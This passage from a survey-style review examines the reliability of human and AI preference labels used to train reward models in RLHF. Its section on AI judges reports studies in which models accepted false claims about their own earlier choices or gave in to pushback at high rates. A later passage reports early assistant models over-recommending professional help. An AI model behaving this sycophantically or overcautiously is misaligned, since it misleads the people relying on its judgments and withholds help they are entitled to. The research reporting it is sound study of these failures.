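The strict annotator looks far more consistent, though their opinion is no more settled. If the harmless prompts formed a theme of their own, the strict annotator's ratio for that theme would be higher, at 0.29 compared with 0.18. But the sorting procedure could leave prompts without a theme, and this seems most likely for the harmless ones. They would then count only in the ratio's denominator. The appendices don't test whether the limit at 100 explains the correlation.

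The ratio also penalises annotators for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. If the two school prompts share a theme, an annotator who rates them very differently gets a higher ratio, even though the researchers expected that difference. An annotator who rates every privacy prompt 90 gets a perfect score.

This weakens the paper's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers do not show how these counts produce 18.6%. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of about 91. The two counts together would be 18.6%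 of about 150, but the combined count would include verdicts that changed after removing the consistent annotators. The researchers also do not report how many verdicts change after dropping a random half.

Even a better measure might not identify people to screen out in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, which depended more on the theme than on the person.

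### Choices swapped without warning

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice a change to a choice they have just made, using a version of the choice blindness experiment with AI replies instead of faces. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one reply, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

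Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as a morning star. The reply swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Participants who did not object were not necessarily fooled, however. In 69 cases (34.5%), the explanation fitted the reply that the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they were still thinking of it. In 42 cases (21%), it fitted the swapped reply, which is clear evidence that the participant had adopted it. In 71 cases, it was too vague to tell, as in "Good response. I like it". The page also made swaps hard to spot by hiding the other reply, which professional annotation tools often keep on the screen.

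Wu's 91% non-detection rate shows that annotators who explain their choices cannot be relied on to notice if the system has recorded the wrong one. This can happen by accident. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that affected the preferred response in nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed for months. The 91% rate does not measure how many ordinary labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choices before the swap, and those choices may have been sound. People can have a good reason to prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and forget moments later which one it was.

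Before any swaps in the experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This measures disagreement between people, who can disagree without either making a mistake.

### AI judges as replacements

Replacing annotators with AI judges makes labels more consistent. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and GPT-4o each labelled the topics of news articles twice. On the same agreement scale as before, the person's two sets of labels scored 0.80 and GPT-4o's scored 0.93. *TaP* (2025) reports that AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90% of preference pairs, compared with almost 80% for people. Agreement between people and AI judges was around 80% and reached 90% for some pairings, which the researchers take as evidence that AI labels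 reflect human preferences.

AI judges may agree with each other because they share a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that matching human labels also means little when the annotators had no opinion on what they were labeling.

Wu tested how firmly fifteen AI judges held to their choices. Each judge chose between two replies and gave reasons, for 200 pairs. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In another test, Wu stated the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Most judges gave in, at a median rate of 91.4% across thirteen judges. A coding error made the results of this test unusable for the other two.

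In another version, the judges first gave their choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", but the other eleven models showed no significant rise. Six models corrected the false claim almost every time in both versions.

These results do not give an error rate for AI labels either, because a judge that labels training data usually gives one verdict and nobody argues with it. The pressure result is more relevant when the text being judged already contains someone's opinion, such as a user insisting on a wrong answer. The models, which ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Haiku 4.5, were also mostly small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer judges may behave differently.

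### How reward models react to wrong labels

In a third experiment, Wu tested how many labeling errors a reward model could tolerate by randomly reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu trained a reward model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion on each version, then measured their accuracy and margin on unaltered test pairs. Accuracy is how often the model scores the preferred reply higher, and the margin is the average difference in score between the preferred and rejected replies.

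The small model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy changed much less, with the small model losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and 4.5 points when 30% were. Wu concludes that developers who watch only accuracy could miss serious damage.

The choice formula predicts this pattern. If P is the probability that a person prefers A, and a share s of labels is reversed at random, the probability that a label favours A is

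(1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

With P = 73% and s = 20%, the result is 64%. The fitted gap between the scores falls from 1 to 0.57, but A still scores higher, as it would for any s below 50% given enough data. A smaller gap is not harmful in itself. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the developer could reduce τ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, by that proportion and get the same trained model.

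Labelling errors do harm when the reward model learns to rank replies in the wrong order. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, selected the reply each reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. With half of the training labels reversed, the selected replies were no better than random ones, even though the corrupted model's own scores for them rose as it chose from more replies. Reversing half of the labels leaves no information in them, but the model still tended to give longer replies higher scores.

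The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because people are least consistent on close calls, as the three-day retest showed, though their mistakes should do less damage than Wu's reversals. Wu reversed every label among the close pairs, which teaches the model the opposite preference, while annotators who waver still tend to pick the answer they favour.

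### Tired and distressed raters

Judgments may also change during a job. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations at a large technology company began to show fatigue after an hour. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes considering annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning items to label. None of these studies measured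 whether fatigue changes which AI answers people prefer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that they might. Their hypothesis is that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse and violence, come to favour replies that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Suppose that stress affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. The overall preference for it rises by

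0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

An even split becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the score gap. Training can magnify this change. It multiplies the odds of producing the validating reply by exp(0.12/τ), so they more than triple if τ is 0.1.

Shared conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between their answers within a group is 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides as much information as 48 independent raters.

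All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters, and the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation. They propose an audit that would measure whether models give especially validating replies to distressed users. Their proposed pilot uses three versions of Tülu 3 8B, for which GPT-4o supplied preference ratings, so it would mainly test the measuring method. Testing the prediction that raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material would require companies' internal records or a controlled experiment.

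### Collecting more labels or modelling the noise

Collecting enough labels can average out individual inconsistency, but not a bias that annotators share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human preferences about advertising in AI replies, supports the first point. When the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each, the reliability was between 0.966 and 0.975, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A shared bias would appear in both halves, so high reliability does not rule it out. In PluriHarms, more ratings of the app prompts would average out the individual swings, but more ratings of the reactor prompts would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

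Another response is to improve the noise model, for example by giving each annotator or question its own reliability parameter. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the types of label in their taxonomy need different treatment, because no extra parameter can recover a preference that a person does not have, while a constructed preference contains information as long as the wording stays the same. They add that standard noise models cannot handle errors biased towards leniency, but their evidence for this depends on the inconsistency ratio.

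The two sides overlap, because a model that learned a β near zero for greetings would largely ignore those labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for non-attitudes. But to learn how reliable each person is, the model needs data that distinguishes people who contradict themselves from people who disagree with others.

In the simplest version of their proposal, annotators would see 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. Each annotator would need at least 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate of consistency. On a job with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. More expensive versions add reworded questions or a second session one to two weeks later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown whether filtering or weighting labels by such checks produces a better reward model.

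## Wording, order and answer formats

Repeated items can show that an annotator's answers are unstable, but the cause often lies in the task. An annotation task is a kind of questionnaire. The annotator reads instructions, applies a criterion to the answers on the screen and responds on a preset scale, and each of these can shift the response. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives a classic example from survey research. People respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although a yes to one amounts to a no to the other. Questions of opinion are more vulnerable to such effects than questions of fact.

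AI developers have less evidence about their own forms. Lambert considers interface design for preference data more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to the interface affect its users.

### The same job in five layouts

Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of data-collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. In late 2022 they hired 917 online workers in the United States to say whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the task. All versions had the same tutorial, definitions and 3,000 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

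| Version | Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

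Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators in versions D and E found less of whichever category they looked for on their second pass through the tweets, possibly because they were tired. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite found a larger order effect. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Random assignment makes it likely that the layouts caused the differences in Kern and colleagues' own experiment, but the experiment cannot show which layout gives the right answer.

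The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each version, using BERT, an older language model that was popular for such tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't. When tested on labels pooled from all five versions, the classifiers scored between 77.2% and 80.2% for offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% for hate speech. The models trained on version A were the worst at detecting offensive language no matter which version the test labels came from, so a mismatch between training and test formats does not explain their lower accuracy.

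The classifiers also disagreed with each other. On the usual agreement scale, where 1 is perfect, agreement between their predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Part of this disagreement could come from differences between annotators rather than between layouts. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a second batch of labels from the same layout.

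The results apply only partly to preference labels. If a layout makes annotators object more readily to both answers in a pair, and to the same degree, the difference between the two scores stays the same. A layout affects comparisons only when it changes one answer's score more than the other's, and we can't tell from labels on single tweets how often that happens.

### Instructions and suggested answers

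Survey researchers' rules for wording transfer easily to annotation. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in the short course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend putting definitions on the screen rather than behind a link, writing at or below a tenth-grade reading level, and testing the task on a few annotators first. They also warn against double-barrelled questions, which ask about two things at once. For example, an annotator who thinks the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one cannot correctly answer "Which answer is more helpful and less harmful?" Commercial contracts allow some time for a trial. Lambert describes a typical six-week delivery, with the first weeks used for calibration, and expects developers to discard more of the early batches.

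Minor rewording can change a rating. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that had the same meaning and differed only in surface wording. They did not design the survey as a controlled experiment, so the figure is rough.

What annotators do before they start rating can also affect their ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who first went through an elicitation step, meant to bring their lived experience into the task, with 44 people who did not. The elicitation group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78), whether or not the study classed them as having lived experience. Their ratings of the same item also varied more (2.05 bits of entropy against 1.88), though the control group had only about 15 raters per item against 20, which by itself slightly lowers measured entropy. Their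 median session took 51 minutes instead of 44. The study has no correct harm rating to compare the new labels with, so whether they are better depends on whether the developer wants judgments that draw on personal experience.

Some tasks show annotators a suggested answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people review suggestions from an AI system. Eckman and colleagues reproduce an item from that study, in which a table gives a company's 2020 emissions in one category as 533. Annotators are told that the AI's figure is 523 and asked whether this is correct, with a box for entering the right number. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means checking the table and typing. Eckman and colleagues warn that such suggestions can lead to automation bias, in which people trust the machine too readily.

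### Which answers appear together

A comparison can only reveal preferences about qualities on which the answers differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those annotators express. For example, if no pair contains a well-explained refusal, the labels cannot show whether people like such refusals.

Anthropic gave annotators different instructions for the two halves of its HH-RLHF dataset. For the helpful half, annotators asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful answer, taking accuracy and completeness into account. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic deliberately left "harm" undefined to get more varied conversations, and the resulting questions ranged from violent crimes to what the model would write if it were eating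 alphabet soup.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled about 4,200 of the answers that the dataset records as the harmless choice. In 11.8% of cases the model had refused or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5% it had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the dataset's annotators had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

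Such labels are correct as comparisons, but a developer who reads "less harmful" as "harmless" will misunderstand them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports a related problem, which is that Anthropic's models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn of a conversation.

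One remedy is to also ask whether the better answer is acceptable on its own. Another is to include stronger answers from other sources, but this conflicts with developers' common preference for collecting labels on answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one. That model may not yet produce any good answers.

### What came just before

Annotators usually judge many items in a row, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that the order of the items affects their judgments. Eckman and colleagues distinguish assimilation, where the annotator's judgment moves towards the previous item, from contrast, where it moves away.

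*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports what looks like a contrast effect. One annotator noticed becoming more sensitive to objectivity after a run of highly subjective texts, and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. This is one person's impression, but the paper points to similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

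The usual remedy is to give each annotator the items in a different random order, so that no single sequence biases everyone's judgment of an item in the same direction. This increases disagreement between annotators, and the Estonian team suspects that it accounts for some of the disagreement they found. For training, random ordering is usually still worthwhile because it turns a shared bias into scattered errors.

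The order of the two answers in a comparison can also affect the choice, and language models acting as judges tend to favour the first. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) showed GPT-3.5 every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if the model preferred a different answer. Each comparison cost about 1.3 cents, roughly twice as much as a single rating. Doing the same with people would double a much larger bill, so it is cheaper to randomise which answer comes first.

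### Ratings against rankings

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether people prefer the same AI answer when they rate answers one at a time and when they compare them, much as psychologists had tested choices and prices. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators saw pairs of the same answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers turned each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer and compared it with the direct choice. These are the results for 500 pairs:

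| | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 | Called them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answer 1 higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Rated answer 2 higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Rated them equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. Most of these cases involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Ties are common with ratings because annotators scored about 80% of answers above the midpoint, which makes it easy for two answers to get the same score. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

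Some of the conflict is probably ordinary disagreement, because the people who rated and the people who chose were apparently not the same. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives

40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1%

where 40.6% is the share of pairs on which the formats agreed and 45.0% is the share with a tie in only one of them. By this rough comparison, switching from ratings to choices lowered agreement no more than switching from one person to another did. The two figures may pool annotators differently, so a real effect of the format could still be hiding in them.

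GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the choices, so its results are harder to attribute to differences between raters. Its ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time, though the model's randomness may account for some of that.

Disagreements were more common when the two answers were similarly good, and Bansal and colleagues think that annotators then based their judgement on a single quality. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which quality each format favours. In one example, annotators preferred the denser of two answers in a direct comparison but marked it down for its density when rating it. The abstract describes the opposite, with higher ratings for dense answers and more weight on accuracy in comparisons.

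The evaluation format also affected which reward model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, they generated 64 answers with Alpaca-7B, a small model, and used each reward model to pick the best. Human annotators then judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When annotators compared the answers directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points over a randomly picked answer, and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When annotators rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on choices.

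The paper concludes that each evaluation format favours the method trained in the same format. The advantage of training on choices is clear when people compare responses, but the advantage of training on ratings when they rate them is 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553. A more cautious reading is that direct comparison revealed a difference that ratings did not. Either way, the evaluation format could have changed which method a developer chose.

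### Ties and "I don't know"

Some forms, such as Anthropic's early eight-point scale, don't let annotators say that neither answer is better. In Bansal and colleagues' study, annotators called the two answers equal 30.9% of the time. Without that option, they would have had to choose one.

Forced choices do damage when annotators choose for an irrelevant reason. An annotator who can't follow either of two pieces of code may pick the longer one every time, and the reward model will learn to favour longer answers. Forced choices are harmless if annotators pick at random, because half of the labels then favour each answer and the reward model correctly gives both about the same score.

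It helps to offer separate options for "equally good" and "can't judge", because the first is an opinion about the answers, while the second is closer to a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

Bansal and colleagues removed ties before training because the usual loss has no place for them. A developer could instead count a tie as half a label for each answer:

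loss = −½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A)

The training loss for a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, so a tie teaches the reward model that the answers are about equally good. "Can't judge" should not be treated as a tie, because a person's inability to decide is not evidence that the answers are equally good.

An opt-out such as "can't judge" also tempts raters, especially those paid by the item, because it is the quickest answer. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people save effort by settling for an answer that is good enough.

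### Three meanings of "helpful"

Even careful annotators may interpret the same question differently. Psychologists call the quality that a question is supposed to measure a construct, and a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in every person or group. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that "helpful" may lack this invariance, because one annotator could take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

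Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam. Reply A explains the rules for retaking it, reply B offers comfort and reply C sets out a study plan. The three annotators might rank the replies like this:

| Reads "helpful" as | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | A | C | B |
| Supportive | B | A | C |
| Actionable | C | B | A |

Two of the three annotators prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B. These majority preferences form a cycle, and the choice formula fits the labels best by giving all three replies the same score. The reward model therefore rates the replies as equally helpful, although none of the annotators believes they are.

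Repeating the questions would not reveal the problem, because each annotator would give the same answers next week.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods. In a cognitive interview, researchers ask annotators to explain how they understood the question. In differential item functioning analysis, researchers compare people from different groups who score alike on the construct overall and check whether they still answer a particular question differently. If they do, the question probably means something different to each group. The analysis needs information about the annotators and several questions on the same construct, but most preference datasets have only one question.

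If annotators disagree because they want different things from an assistant, a developer might train a model that adapts to each user, but if they only understood a word differently, the developer should reword the question. These causes are hard to separate in practice, because someone who thinks assistants should be comforting has a good reason to read "helpful" as "comforting".

### Judging RLHF as a survey

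D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, regard RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it gathers and combines people's judgments and also determines what a model may say. They examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how companies select and instruct raters. They argue that the results are far less pluralistic than the phrase "human preferences" suggests, because companies tell raters in advance what good behaviour is and then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. They also find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose views a model reflects.

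By the standards of survey research, they find RLHF lacking in four areas, which are construct validity, the definition of the population, aggregation and interpretation. Construct validity means that a measurement captures what it claims to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks it down into kinds of evidence that would apply to helpfulness labels roughly as follows:

- Content validity: the labels cover everything that makes an answer helpful, including parts that an annotator cannot check in a few minutes.
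- Criterion validity: the preferred answers turn out to help the people who use them.
- Convergent and discriminant evidence: the labels go along with related qualities, such as accuracy, and not with unrelated ones, such as length.

Agreement between annotators establishes none of these, since people can agree on the wrong thing.

A company could reply that it never meant to run a survey and only wants raters to apply its policy. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators and shows that the wording of a question often implies one of them. This distinction can be used to decide when the company's reply works.

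| Role | Question that fits it | Who should answer | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: apply the designers' views | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | As error, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error, which a majority vote can reduce |
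| Evidence about community standards | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative group, or good judges of local opinion | As a real division, recorded as a percentage |
| Authority: decide for the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

A skewed sample of raters is not a problem in the first role, as long as they know the policy, but it is a serious one in the last, where their claim to decide depends on their being representative. The criticisms from survey research therefore apply most strongly when a company presents its labels as the public's values.

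Coyne's main proposal is to split annotation into separate dimensions and collect judgments on each in the way that suits it. Medical accuracy could go to doctors, house style to trained contractors with an answer key, and offensiveness to a cross-section of the public. The proposal is a philosophical argument, not a tested method, and someone would still have to decide which role annotators should play for each dimension. Harmfulness, for example, could plausibly fit any of the three.

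### Redesigning a comparison task

Consider a job with 10,000 comparisons at 50 cents each, or $5,000 in total. Each screen shows two answers and asks, "Which answer is better?" A redesigned version could replace that question with three:

- Which answer has fewer factual errors?
- Which answer gives the user clearer next steps?
- Which answer responds better to how the user feels?

Under each question, the annotator can pick either answer, "equally good" or "can't judge".

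Randomising the order of the pairs, and of the answers within each pair, takes almost no effort. Suppose answer A should score one point higher than answer B in log-odds, but annotators add half a point to whichever answer comes first. If A always came first, the fitted gap would be 1.5, and if it always came second, 0.5. With random positions, annotators choose A 82% of the time when it is first and 62% when it is second, an average of 72%, which gives a gap of 0.94. Annotators still favour the first answer, but this now adds slight noise to the labels instead of consistently helping A or B.

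No-opinion options cost more. If annotators called 31% of pairs equal, as in Bansal and colleagues' study, the developer would need about 14,500 comparisons to get 10,000 clear choices, which would add about $2,200. Training on the ties as well would recover some of this cost. People may also use "can't judge" to save effort, but developers can watch for annotators who pick it unusually often or fast.

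Repeating 5% of the original pairs adds only $250 to the cost, but it limits how the developer can divide the work. At the recommended 15 to 20 repeats per person, 500 repeats are enough for only 25 to 33 annotators, each judging several hundred pairs. Spreading the job over hundreds of people, as Kern and colleagues did, would leave each with two or three repeats, too few to judge anyone's consistency. The three annotators who interpret "helpful" differently would still pass this check, because each applies their own interpretation consistently.

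Separate criteria address that problem, because each question leaves less room for interpretation. If annotators agree on which answer is more comforting and which has clearer steps, but disagree about which is better overall, they have different priorities rather than different interpretations of a word. Three questions cost less than three times as much as one, since annotators read the answers only once. If 30 of the 50 cents pays for reading and 20 for deciding, a comparison with three questions costs 90 cents.

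With all four changes and the same share of ties on each question, 10,000 clear choices per question would cost about $13,700. The original $5,000 would buy about 3,700 per question. None of these studies trained reward models on both designs, so it is unknown whether fewer but cleaner labels would produce a better model.

Splitting the question also leaves someone to put the pieces back together. Suppose answer A leads by one point on accuracy and trails by two on emotional support. If accuracy gets a share w of the weight and support gets the rest, A comes out ahead only if

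w × 1 − (1 − w) × 2 > 0

which requires w to be more than two-thirds. Under the plain question, each annotator chose a weight without saying so. Now the developer has to choose one for everybody.

Some guidelines separate the criteria strictly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, told annotators to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and ignore safety, so a clear and complete answer to a dangerous request would score well. Such labels are usable only with a separate safety score and a rule for combining the two. That balance is easy to get wrong. Anthropic had earlier collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and many of its early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for harmlessness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share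 of helpfulness prompts.

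## What annotators think they are judging

Two annotators who want the same things can still give opposite labels, because they may disagree about what they are judging. Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, while another doesn't buy one. An annotator judging who ended up better off will choose the winner, while one judging who made the better decision will choose the other person, since lottery tickets lose money on average. The question "Which do you prefer?" allows both readings.

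The ambiguity matters most when annotators judge segments, which are stretches of behaviour that unfold over several steps, like the video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. To learn anything from a choice between two segments, a developer has to assume something about what the annotator was responding to.

### Points, prospects and decisions

Suppose that each step an agent takes earns or loses points, called rewards, and that annotators know roughly what these are. Christiano and colleagues, like most developers since, assumed that annotators add up a segment's rewards. This total, called the segment's partial return, takes the place of the score in the choice formula.

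Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that partial return leaves out where a segment starts and where it leads. In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost no points so far and the second has lost some, so partial return ranks the car that is about to crash higher.

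Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) the highest total it can expect if it first takes action a. Then

regret = sum over all steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

A segment with no mistakes has a regret of zero, and each mistake adds to it. A third account, change in expected return, compares the agent's prospects before and after the segment:

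change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

An annotator who follows one of these accounts tends to choose the segment with less regret or the larger change.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences with a driving game. A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Suppose the van starts five moves from the goal, the direct route has no coins, and the van can collect each coin only once. Route A goes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. Route B goes three moves towards the goal. From a distance of d moves, the best possible total is 50 − d, so V(start) is 45.

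| | Partial return | V(end) | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 42 | −1 + 42 − 45 = −4 | 4 |
| Route B | −3 | 48 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, an annotator who judges by partial return picks route A 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret or by change in expected return picks it 2% of the time, even though all three value moves, coins and the goal in the same way.

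Regret and change in expected return always agree when nothing is left to chance, as here. To separate them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Coming out where a sheep is standing costs 50 points and ends the game. Suppose the van is four moves from the goal and enters a tunnel with two equally likely exits, one a single move from the goal and the other with the sheep. Entering costs a move, so the gamble is worth

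−1 + ½ × 49 + ½ × (−50) = −1.5

Driving on is worth 46, so entering the tunnel is a terrible decision. But suppose the van enters the tunnel and gets lucky, and the annotator compares that segment with one in which the van drove one move down the road.

| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the tunnel and comes out near the goal | −1 | +2 | 47.5 |
| Drives one move towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 0 |

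An annotator who counts points has no preference between the tunnel and the road. One who looks at the van's prospects prefers the tunnel, and one who judges the decision prefers the road.

### What a mistaken account costs

Partial return can fail even when annotators follow it perfectly. Suppose every segment lasts three moves. Adding 2 points to the reward for each move raises every partial return by 6, so the differences between segments stay the same. The labels therefore fit a reward of +1 per move as well as they fit the true reward of −1. But a van that earns a point per move does best by driving forever and never reaching the goal. Labels can rule out the +1 reward only if some segments end early.

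Regret does not have this problem. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret are enough to find a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. They also report that regret predicted real people's choices better than partial return did and usually led to better-performing agents.

A developer who is wrong about how annotators judge may still get a good agent by luck. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The learned function then measures how far each action falls short of the best one, rather than the reward it earns. An agent that always picks the action with the smallest shortfall behaves well, even though the developer has mistaken the shortfall for reward.

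The distinction mostly disappears when a language model gives a single reply, because the usual training methods treat the whole reply as one step. It matters again when annotators judge part of a longer exchange. Suppose one assistant answers a vague request immediately and another first asks what the user needs. The immediate answer has given the user more so far, but asking may have been the better decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models that carry out longer tasks.

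### Making people fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to fit a chosen formula, instead of looking for one that fit people better. Online participants learned a version of the driving game by playing it, then compared pairs of short segments. Because the researchers had taught everyone the point values, they could check which account each choice matched. They did not give these values to the algorithm that learned from the labels.

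The first experiment showed some participants each segment's partial return ("score") and others its regret ("opportunity cost"), without telling them to use these figures. A control group saw neither. This tested whether people can be influenced at all. The method would not work for real essays or conversations, because nobody knows their true score.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". Judging by the biggest possible final score is equivalent to judging by regret when both segments start in the same place. Participants practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, before labelling 50 more. The final question also named the quantity they had learned, so the experiment tested the combined effect of training and wording.

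The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which corresponds to partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which corresponds to regret.

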